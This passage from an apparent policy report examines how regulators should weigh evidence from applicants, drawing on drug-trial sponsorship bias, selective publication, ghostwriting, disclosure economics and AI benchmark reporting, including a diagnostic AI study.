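Four reviews in the same collection received money from competitors in the sugar and water industries, and all four concluded that the sweetened drinks were bad for weight. The sample is again tiny, but it is a reason to ask who paid for studies unfavorable to an applicant's product as well as for favorable ones.

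### The same drugs under different funders

A weakness of the Cochrane ratios is that companies and universities do not test the same things, so companies may get better results because they have better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs. For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and then funded 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, made by its rival Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of them. In three other trials of the same two drugs, where Wyeth was not the only funder, Effexor did better in one.

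Oostrom used 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics to compare how the same drug performed against the same alternatives with and without its manufacturer's involvement. On average, a drug beat the placebo, or the weakest treatment in the trial, by 0.35 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when the manufacturer was involved, so Oostrom describes sponsored drugs as appearing 49% more effective. They were also more likely to rank as the most effective treatment in their trial.

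The 49% concerns how much better a drug looks, while the Cochrane ratio of 1.27 concerns how often studies are favourable. A small increase in apparent effectiveness can move many trials from "no clear effect" to "it works", or hardly any, depending on how close they already were to the threshold.

Oostrom found a gap of 39% when comparing company trials with trials that had no commercial sponsor, and 83% when comparing only company trials with each other. In the second comparison, each company had a reason to make its own drug look good and the other's look bad. So if an applicant's study and a competitor's study disagree, the difference between them is likely to exaggerate how far the applicant's study is from the truth.

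Oostrom's design is much better than a simple comparison of funders, but sponsors were not randomly assigned to trials, so hidden differences between the trials could remain. The evidence also comes mostly from antidepressant trials. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Choosing the comparator

A company can make a mediocre product look good by comparing it with something worse. Suppose a new antidepressant helps 50% of patients, a placebo helps 35% and the best existing drug helps 55%. A trial against the placebo would correctly show that the new drug works, but doctors would not learn from it that an existing drug works better.

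Oostrom found that companies did tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors. The 49% figure excludes this advantage because it comes from trials with the same competitors, so the total benefit a company gets from running its own trials may be larger.

Researchers have even more choices to make in economic studies, because they must also pick prices and time periods. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a review of studies on cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that every company-sponsored study rated the sponsor's drug as good value against its comparators, including other companies' statins. Two rival drugs cannot each be better value than the other for the same patients at the same prices, so the studies could all be correct only if they covered different circumstances. A health service would then need to know which of those circumstances matched its own.

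Competitors can choose a convenient test too. In 1996, a review without company funding found that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found the herb did not work for major depression. Both findings could be true. Oostrom quotes the criticism that the patients in Pfizer's trial were seriously depressed, a group that even the herb's strongest advocates did not expect it to help.

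For a driverless truck, the equivalent would be to compare its crash rate on dry highways with that of human drivers on all roads in all weather. Even if both rates were accurate, the comparison would not show whether the truck was safer than a human driver in the same conditions.

### Choosing the outcome and the analysis

Researchers usually measure several outcomes and can analyse each in more than one way. If they decide what to emphasise after seeing the data, they can often find a favourable result. Trial plans specify the main outcome and the method of analysis in advance, partly to prevent this.

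*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that the FDA judged negative. The only publication combined them and reported a statistically significant benefit. The plan had been to fill in the missing scores of patients who dropped out with their last recorded score, but the article used a statistical model instead. Many statisticians prefer such models, so a reader would have had no reason to object to the method itself. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned method, the benefit was small and could have been due to chance.

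The article contained the negative results of the individual trials, but they began on the fifth page of the results section, and the abstract left them out.

### Trials that never appear

Selective reporting can also keep a whole study from being published. This is hard for readers to detect because they cannot tell how many studies went unpublished. For new drugs, however, the FDA has a nearly complete list of mid-stage and late-stage trials, because companies seeking approval must report them all.

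In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA files on antidepressant trials with the journal articles about them. The files covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of these. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look positive, and three were presented as negative or questionable.

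A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, but by the FDA's analysis only 51% were. The published results also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the complete data did, and 69% more effective for one drug. The drugs still beat the placebo in the complete data, so the published results exaggerated a real effect. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

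The 2022 follow-up looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The agency judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals published accurate reports of all of them. Journals published accurate reports of seven of the other 15 (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs, though the follow-up counts the older trials slightly differently. The exaggeration also fell.

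| | Older antidepressants | Newer antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Exaggeration | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The drugs behind these averages differed widely. Journals accurately reported every trial of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, two of the newer drugs. Of the seven vilazodone trials, they published the two positive ones and none of the five negative ones. The remaining exaggeration disappeared when Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, partly because the agency approves the doses that did well.

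Non-publication may account for much of the sponsorship effect that Oostrom measured. Adding 77 unpublished trials to the data reduced the effect by 20%, but there were probably many more that nobody could find. Oostrom used trial registries to guess how many, and estimated that including them all would reduce the effect by 50% to 90%. That estimate assumes that the missing trials resemble the 77 that were found. Differences in dose, trial length and type of patient explained only about 4% of the effect, though with a very wide margin of error.

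In 2005, medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, and a 2007 law required companies to post results. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Attitudes to secrecy were changing at the same time, so registration may not be the only cause. Enforcement of the 2007 law cannot be the whole explanation, since Turner and colleagues report more than $5 billion in uncollected fines.

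An agency that cannot demand every study should at least ask how many were done. Even a rough count of the studies it has not seen helps, as the next section explains.

### Favourable wording

Researchers can report their results correctly and still draw a conclusion that the results do not support. Lundh and colleagues found that results and conclusions agreed 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others.

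*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent animal studies of statins reported larger benefits than industry-funded ones. However, the industry-funded studies more often drew conclusions that favoured the drug (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 independent studies). The samples are small enough that this difference in conclusions could be chance, but the paper is a reason not to assume that company money always inflates the reported benefits.

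Independent authors also overstate their conclusions. In the sweetener research, one of the 23 reviews without industry sponsorship had favourable results, but 15 had favourable conclusions. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted mixed results as unfavourable and "the evidence is inconclusive" as a favourable conclusion. An official can avoid most of the problem by reading a study's results before its summary.

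### Ghostwriting

In ghostwriting, a company's employees write an article and outside experts put their names to it. Readers then think the article is independent, so they have no reason to allow for the company's interest.

In 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review concluding that the weedkiller Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Its named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto, which made Roundup. In 2017, a lawsuit revealed an internal email in which a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review that way.

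The journal retracted the review only in late 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Martin van den Berg, the editor who made the decision, said that nobody had complained to him before that July, when the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked for a retraction. He said he retracted the article mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently helped write it without being listed as authors. He also criticised its reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed.

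Officials had kept using the review. Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* mentions a 2024 guideline from New Zealand's health service that cited the review as evidence that glyphosate, the active ingredient, has low acute toxicity.

Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the article's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for their contributions. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, said in 2017 that it had found no evidence that he broke its rules on ghostwriting. In July 2026, 66 scientists, ten of whom declare interests connected with glyphosate, called for the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that the editor identified no scientific error. They say that Williams, Kroes and Munro could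 not have seen the missing studies, which belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that they stated this in the article. They also point out that regulators who later saw all the studies reached similar conclusions.

The defenders have a point about the science, because retracting an article whose authors misled readers about who wrote it does not show that glyphosate is dangerous. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, but European and American regulators have disagreed, and the retraction does not settle that dispute.

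But some of the confirmation is less independent than it looks. Borgert and colleagues cite a 2015 review whose lead author, Helmut Greim, is one of the 66, and a 2016 review written by expert panels, with Williams as lead author. In 2018, journals issued long corrections to three of Williams's papers on glyphosate because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto. The regulators' own assessments carry more weight, since their staff could examine the underlying studies.

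An agency that discovers ghostwriting should therefore treat the article as a statement from the company and re-examine the data. If it has been counting three outside experts as three independent opinions, it should stop. It should not conclude from the ghostwriting alone that the product is harmful.

### In defence of company studies

Some of the gap between sponsored and independent studies comes from differences in which products they test. A company that has already screened out its weak products will get more good results than a university team that tests whatever seems interesting. Oostrom found that companies did fund trials of more effective drugs. The Cochrane ratios include this effect, so they probably overstate bias in the usual sense.

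Companies can also afford to run trials well. Lundh and colleagues found better blinding in company-funded trials, and in Siena and colleagues' sample, trials funded only by companies were more likely to have a full protocol available (92%, against 72% of the others). But data were available to others for only one of these 303 trials, and for only 15 of the remaining 297.

Not every field shows a sponsorship effect. In surgery, five of eleven studies found one, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. A study of heart and circulation trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, found almost no connection between company involvement and the size of the treatment effect. But 88% of its trials had industry funding, and its authors acknowledge that there may have been too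 few trials without it for a fair comparison. The same problem arises with new AI systems, for which there is little independent evidence.

The average effect of funding is weak evidence about any particular study. For 15 of the newer antidepressant trials, journals reported a positive result and the FDA's own analysis agreed. Knowing who paid for a study gives an agency a reason to ask for the protocol and the unpublished results. If the applicant provides them and they are in order, much of the reason for suspicion is gone.

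### What researchers have measured for AI

AI research has no established equivalent of the Cochrane estimate. Researchers have documented selective reporting and extensive company involvement, but they have not shown how much more favourable a study's findings become when an AI developer pays for it.

The best evidence of selective reporting comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking for which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Llama 4 Maverick first appeared near the top of the ranking in a version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the version that people could download ranked far lower.

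LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed the paper's estimates of how much private testing raised scores. It said that all developers were welcome to submit more models, and that it was not unfair for some to test more than others. But equal access would not solve the problem for a reader who sees only the best score. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the dispute.

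Developers also run many benchmarks themselves. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test that OpenAI had paid Epoch AI, a research group, to build. Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 the following April and got about 10%. The gap is not clear evidence of a sponsorship effect, because the released model was a different version from the one OpenAI tested in December, and the two tests may have used different amounts of computing and different sets of problems. To isolate the effect of the tester, someone would have to compare results for the same model on the same test with the same settings, as Oostrom did with drugs.

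The available numbers on funding measure how much research companies take part in. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one industry author, up from 22% in 2000. Companies built 96% of the largest models in 2021. Independent comparisons may therefore be scarce, but these figures don't show that the company papers are wrong, or by how much.

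Medical AI comes closest to the drug research, because hospitals can check a developer's figures on their own patients. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The usual measure of such a model is the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. In a 2021 study at the University of Michigan's hospital, Wong and colleagues found a score of 0.63, and the model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model for the hospital first. The study covered one product at one hospital, and a model can do worse in a new place even if its developer was honest.

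Often there are no published studies of an AI product to compare by funder. In 2021, van Leeuwen and colleagues reviewed 100 AI radiology products on sale in Europe and found no peer-reviewed studies of how well 64 of them worked. About half of the papers they did find were independent of the seller.

The figure of 1.27 comes from medicine, and the effect in AI might be larger or smaller. Selective reporting is easier in AI. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, whereas a developer can rerun many benchmarks cheaply and need not register any of the attempts. On the other hand, once a developer releases a model, outsiders can repeat a public benchmark within days. But an agency with the power to refuse permission would have to decide before the release, when outsiders cannot yet do this.

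## How far should an agency discount evidence from an applicant?

An agency that must decide before outsiders can repeat a company's tests has to judge how far to trust the company's own results. The average effect of sponsorship on study results is a poor guide to any one study, so the agency can learn more by asking how likely the company would have been to submit the same evidence if its product were unsafe.

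### What one reported pass is worth

Suppose a safe system passes a certain test 80% of the time and an unsafe one passes 5% of the time. A pass is then 16 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. The agency multiplies its earlier odds that the system is safe by this ratio. If it thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a pass moves the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, which is a 94% probability that the system is safe. An agency that started at 10% would reach 64%.

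This assumes that the company ran one test and would have reported a failure. Suppose instead that it could run ten independent tests and report one pass. A safe system would almost certainly pass at least one. An unsafe system would fail all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the company would still have a pass to report about 40% of the time. The ratio falls to about 2.5 (100 ÷ 40), and the probability that the system is safe falls to about 71%.

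| Tests the company could have run | Likelihood ratio of one reported pass | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 94% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 91% |
| 5 | 4.4 | 82% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50 | 1.1 | 52% |

The company submits the same accurate report in every row. Even a rough count of the tests helps, because the report is strong evidence if there were one or two and almost worthless if there were fifty. Seeing all ten results would help more. A safe system passes about eight tests in ten and an unsafe one usually passes none or one, so an agency that had all the results could nearly always tell them apart.

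Often the agency can only guess how many tests the company ran. If it thinks the company is as likely to have run one test as to have picked the best of ten, the ratio is about 4 and the probability of safety is about 80%. For a company that did run a single test, that probability is 14 percentage points lower than it would be if the agency could rule out the other possibility.

The ten-test calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, so each one gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. Correlated tests give it fewer chances. Ten runs of a truck on the same dry road will probably all miss a fault that appears only in rain, so hiding nine of them conceals little. If the results always agree, the ratio goes back to 16. If ten tests are worth about three independent ones, it is about 7, which gives 87%. But correlation also makes openly reported passes weaker evidence.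 The ratio for ten passes would be about a trillion if the tests were independent, but only 16 if the results were bound to agree. An agency should therefore ask what the company changed between tests.

Some omissions do no harm. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) gives the example of a woman who reports a positive pregnancy test and conceals the result of a drug test, which has no bearing on whether she is pregnant. If she had instead taken 100 pregnancy tests and concealed 99 negative results, her claim to be pregnant would be doubtful.

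Evidence from opponents needs the same correction. One failure from a single test would lower the probability that a system is safe from 50% to 17%. But if a competitor could run ten tests and report one failure, even a safe system would fail at least once in ten tests 89% of the time, so the probability should fall only to 47%.

### Reading silence as bad news

Agencies can sometimes get the missing results without searching for them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, they should assume the box is empty.

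If an agency assumed that companies with unpublished test scores averaged 50 out of 100, every company with more than 50 would publish its score. The remaining companies would then average about 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the lowest-scoring companies had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. An agency can therefore force full disclosure by assuming that any unpublished score is the worst possible.

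Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and gave regulated firms and their regulators as an example. The result holds only if reporting costs nothing and the agency can check every statement, including "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested studying what happens when nobody can verify how many results the seller has, but did not pursue it.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting researcher Ronald Dye examined a related problem, why managers withhold information from shareholders. According to the summary in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), someone with bad evidence can pretend to have none, so full disclosure no longer happens.

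For example, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and only half of companies have run the test. Silent companies include those that never tested, whose products would average 50, and those that tested and did badly. A company that scores below about 41 does better by staying silent, because the agency correctly expects silent companies to average about 41. If 90% of companies run the test, the cut-off drops to 24, so companies can hide less when the agency is more certain that a result exists.

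Unravelling can also fail when the agency has few possible answers, as *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains. Take an agency that will approve any product with an expected score of 60 or more. Suppose every company above 20 reports only that its score is "above 20", and these companies average 60. The agency then approves them all. A company with 90 has no reason to be more precise, since it would get the same approval, and its vague report helps a company with 30 get approved too. An agency can prevent this by rejecting applications without exact scores. It can also grant wider permission for better results, as with truck permits that limit speed or weather, so that the company with 90 gains by proving its score.

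Disclosure costs have a similar effect, because companies with mediocre results may not think it worth paying to certify them. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) applies this to how old information is, with a model in which holders of recent observations pay to certify them and holders of old ones stay silent. A developer that doesn't say which version of a model it tested, or when, may be relying on old results.

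### Registering tests in advance

Registration deals with Dye's problem. If a company must announce each test before running it, the agency knows a result should exist and can again treat a missing one as bad news. In the ten-test example, a reported pass has the full ratio of 16 if the company registered only that test. If it registered ten and reports one pass, the agency can count the other nine as failures, and that record is about 77,000 times as probable from an unsafe system as from a safe one.

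The 2007 American law on trial results gives companies 21 days from enrolling the first patient to register a trial and declare what they will measure, as *Identification Design* (2025) notes. Someone still has to compare the registered plans with the published reports. *Scientific Utopia* (2012) cites a 2009 study in which 31% of adequately registered trials had discrepancies between the registered and published outcomes. Of the discrepancies whose direction the researchers could judge, 82% favoured statistically significant results.

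The results companies report to the registry itself look better. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2019) found no sign of widespread manipulation in them, though smaller companies had more significant late-stage results than the study could explain. It also warns that compulsory registration may discourage some trials, and nobody had measured how many.

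In AI research, registration would mean recording the hypotheses, design and planned analysis in a public, time-stamped entry before the experiments begin. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes this procedure for natural language processing. Registration is easier to evade in AI research than in drug trials. A drug company can hardly enrol hundreds of patients in secret, but a developer can run a benchmark privately, see that the model passes, and then register the test as if it were new. An agency should therefore give registration the most credit when the company could not have run the test beforehand, for instance because the agency released the questions only on the day of the test.

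For older tests, the agency can ask for the complete logs and a signed declaration that the company has left out nothing relevant. The declaration proves little on its own, but it gives the agency grounds to punish the company if someone later discovers a hidden failure.

### When it pays to apply with a worthless product

Companies also choose whether to apply at all, and the approval standard affects who does. The economist Aleksey Tetenov set out the argument in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016). A company with a worthless product gains by applying whenever

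false-approval rate × profit from approval > cost of testing.

If the test costs $50 million and approval would bring $1 billion, the false-approval rate must be below 5% to make the gamble unprofitable. If approval would bring $10 billion, it must be below 0.5%.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much an applicant's potential gain can affect the reliability of approvals. In its example, a drug trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million and has no reason to run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective, even though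 the trial's error rates would be the same.

They also work out the expected profit from submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total.

| What the company must show | Placebo's chance of approval | If approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
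| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The rule in the bottom row is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. A second attempt nearly doubles a placebo's chance of success, as undisclosed tests do.

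Whether repeated testing attracts companies with unsafe systems depends on what each test costs them. An unsafe system that passes 5% of the time has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. If every test costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the company only breaks even on average, so it gains nothing by repeating the test. If it pays $50 million once and the nine reruns are free, it expects to gain about $350 million. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a similar conclusion in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*. When a company tests several claims at once, an agency should correct for the number of tests if extra ones cost nothing, but need not if the cost rises in proportion to the number. Extra AI benchmark runs are usually closer to free than extra drug trials are.

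A later penalty makes the gamble less attractive. If an approved company would face a penalty with some probability once the truth came out, the condition becomes

false-approval rate × (profit − probability of penalty × size of penalty) > cost of testing.

If a test costs $50 million and approval brings a $10 billion profit but also an even chance of a $10 billion penalty, the expected gain from approval falls to $5 billion. The agency can then tolerate a false-approval rate of up to 1%, twice as high as without the penalty. If the expected penalty is at least as large as the profit, a worthless product isn't worth submitting, whatever the false-approval rate. However, a company cannot pay more than it has, and after a catastrophe that may be far less than the penalty.

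A company can also offer to pay if its product fails. Grossman argues that when buyers cannot verify quality but can see whether a product breaks down, they should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty.

Penalties for withholding evidence can make disclosure less likely. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies sellers who must compensate buyers if they are caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. Higher damages, or a greater chance of getting caught, led sellers to disclose less often. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. A fine paid to the state would not have that effect, so the result is a reason to design penalties carefully rather than to abandon them.

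In the basic formula, Bates and colleagues also assume that a company knows whether its product works, which drug companies seldom do. If good products pass a test 80% of the time and bad ones 5%, a company that gives its product a 10% chance of being good would expect to pass about 12.5% of the time. It would therefore apply in some cases where a company sure its product was bad would not, so an agency that wants to deter such applications needs a stricter standard. Bates and colleagues also leave out lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation, which discourage companies from submitting products they believe are bad.

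The threshold depends heavily on the estimated cost of a trial. Tetenov calculates that, at the cost of an average late-stage trial, a false-approval rate of around 15% would deter worthless applications. Bates and colleagues use a low cost because a bluffing company would choose small, cheap trials. An agency should do the same and base its calculation on the cheapest test it would accept, not on what a conscientious company would spend.

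### Who decides when testing stops

A company that reports every result can still influence the outcome by choosing when to stop its research. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and wants approval whether or not its product is good. The results are public as they arrive. The paper compares three arrangements, each resembling a period in American drug regulation.

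In the early twentieth century, companies largely decided when to bring a drug to market. In the model, a company with this power stops its research as soon as the evidence is good enough for the evaluator to prefer approval to rejection. After 1938, the FDA could ask for more evidence. An evaluator who can keep asking, and doesn't pay for the research, demands too much evidence, so companies with discouraging early results give up sooner. After 1962, the FDA could set a standard before the research began. An evaluator who can commit to a standard chooses a lower one than an evaluator who keeps asking, because companies continue when the target is within reach, and both sides do better as a result.

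If research were free and instant, the advance standard would also be better for society than company control, because companies would approve too many harmful drugs. But Henry and Ottaviani find that company control can be better when research is expensive enough or delay does enough damage, because companies would then abandon fewer good products. This is a serious argument for leaving some decisions to applicants. It is weaker where tests are cheap, and it doesn't justify secrecy, since everyone in the model sees all the results.

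A standard set in advance must also allow for companies that check their results repeatedly and stop when chance makes them look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show which rewards ensure that a company has no expected profit from testing a worthless product, whenever it stops. The reward has to follow a running score of the evidence, and the average of that score must never exceed 1 for a worthless product.

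The likelihood ratio from the earlier example works as such a score. Each pass multiplies it by 16 and each failure multiplies it by about 0.21 (20 ÷ 95). For an unsafe system, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the chance that its score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If applying costs $50 million, an agency could let the company test for as long as it liked and grant permission worth up to $5 billion once the score reached 100. It could also split the reward, granting $250 million at a score of 10 and another $2.5 billion at 100. But the company must report every test, because failures keep an unsafe system's score down.

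### When selected results are still informative

An agency can learn something from a company's best results if it knows how the company chose them. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare the highest results from a larger batch with the same number chosen at random. The selected results are sometimes more informative, depending on how luck affects the scores.

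Suppose the 80% and 5% pass rates come from a test with a numerical score, and chance variation in the scores follows a bell curve. If the agency knows it will see the best of ten independent scores, it can raise the pass mark until an unsafe system again has only a 5% chance of passing. A safe system then passes 99.8% of the time instead of 80%. The best of ten scores is higher than a single score but varies less, so it is a more precise measurement once the agency has allowed for the increase.

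If luck instead follows an exponential distribution, in which very high scores are more common, the same procedure gives worse results. The agency can still limit the unsafe system's chance of passing to 5%, but the safe system's chance falls to 57%.

The benefit depends on the agency knowing how many results are in the batch. In a 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues say that uncertainty about that number tends to hurt the evaluator. They also compare one selected result only with one random result. Seeing all ten would be better than either. An agency might still tolerate some selection, because a company that can choose its best results has more reason to collect many.

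*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) tested a related theory in a laboratory experiment. Evaluators gained from selection when they were inclined to approve or roughly neutral, and lost when they were inclined to reject. An agency that puts the burden of proof on the company is usually inclined to reject. The 2018 draft describes conditions in which even a reluctant evaluator can gain, so selection might help such an agency, but the agency should not count on it.

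### Why a flat discount is a mistake

An agency could avoid most of these calculations by discounting all company evidence by the same amount, but this would throw away good evidence and give companies less reason to produce it. If the agency treats every reported pass as the best of ten tests, a company that registered its only test gets 71% where its evidence supports 94%. The company would gain nothing by registering, so it might as well run ten tests in private next time.

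Raising the pass mark for everyone causes a similar problem. In the bell-curve example, a safe system tested only once would have a 47% chance of passing, instead of 80%, if the agency used the mark that suits the best of ten scores. To justify a $50 million test, the company would then need to expect a profit of about $107 million from approval, up from $62.5 million. Some safe products with small markets would never reach the agency. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues on similar grounds that the false-approval rate should not be much lower than the rate that deters worthless applications. That argument concerns what companies will do, and an agency may still want a lower rate for a product that could kill many people.

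The discount should depend on what the company could have hidden. If it registered its tests and handed over every log, the agency can take the results at close to face value, subject to the quality of the tests. If it discloses only that the model passed, the agency should estimate how many attempts the company could have made and how much they differed. With a cheap benchmark, the company could have made hundreds of attempts, in which case the pass would count for almost nothing.

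The estimate will often be rough, and a company that ran one test will resent an agency that assumes it ran ten. So the agency should tell the company what it is assuming and let the company produce records that prove otherwise. An American agency has to give reasons for its decision anyway, and in court it can more easily defend discounting a study because the company did not show its other test runs than because the company paid for the study.

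## How should promised benefits and predicted compliance costs be checked?

A company can disclose every test it ran and still not have measured the benefit it promises. Suppose an AI system finds 90% of the tumours in a test on stored scans, but only 80% when used in a hospital with older scanners. If the radiologists it replaces already find 78%, the gain over the realistic alternative is two percentage points. An agency needs to know that gain to weigh the benefit against a risk, but applicants more often supply the test score because it is the cheapest figure to produce.

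Predictions of what a law will cost companies have a similar weakness, since they also depend on what the companies would have done without it.

### What a diagnosis score says about patients

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft's own researchers ran the study, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet, and 22% when they could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

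*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. The physician or AI system read two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to name a disease. A language model with the full case file supplied the answers. If the physician or AI system ordered a test that the real doctors never did, the model made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have been a clue that the test was unnecessary. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one.

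Microsoft checked both models. Physicians reviewed 508 of the answers and flagged eight as potentially problematic. In-house physicians also marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the marking model on five, usually because it had been too strict. Marking errors are therefore unlikely to explain the system's large lead.

The choice of comparison group had a much bigger effect. In 2025, Microsoft told the 21 physicians in its test not to look anything up, because the original cases were online and search engines might have given them AI-written hints. The physicians scored 20%, and *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that the system's success rate was more than four times as high. In the 2026 study, the system did about 2.3 times as well as physicians with reference materials, although its score had hardly changed. Microsoft had a good reason for the ban,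 but doctors in a clinic do look things up.

Even 36% may be too low a baseline for a large hospital, where a generalist would send a puzzling patient to a specialist. Microsoft did not compare MAI-DxO with specialist teams. In a remote clinic without specialists, a generalist with reference books may be the right comparison.

A hospital could also use a different AI system. In the 2025 test, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% on its own. MAI-DxO, which ran on o3, scored 81.9% in its standard version and 85.5% in its most accurate one, so Microsoft's additions raised the score by between three and seven percentage points. They had a larger effect on cost, with the standard version cutting the estimate per case from $7,850 to $4,735, though these figures were based on list prices for imaginary tests, not hospital bills.

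A health regulator can infer that MAI-DxO is very good at working out hard diagnoses from accurate written answers, which is a strong reason to try it with patients. This is not evidence that patients would recover more often. The simulated patient answers from a complete file in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question. A correct diagnosis also helps only if a doctor acts on it and a treatment exists.

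The 2025 version also didn't show how often the system finds disease in healthy people, because none of the 304 patients was healthy. Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic and ten of them have a serious illness. If the system detects 80% of serious illnesses, it will correctly flag eight people. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, it will raise about 50 false alarms, compared with about ten if it wrongly flags 1%. Its score on the hard cases would be the same either way. The emergency cases are more typical, but a regulator should check whether they include people who turned out to have nothing seriously wrong.

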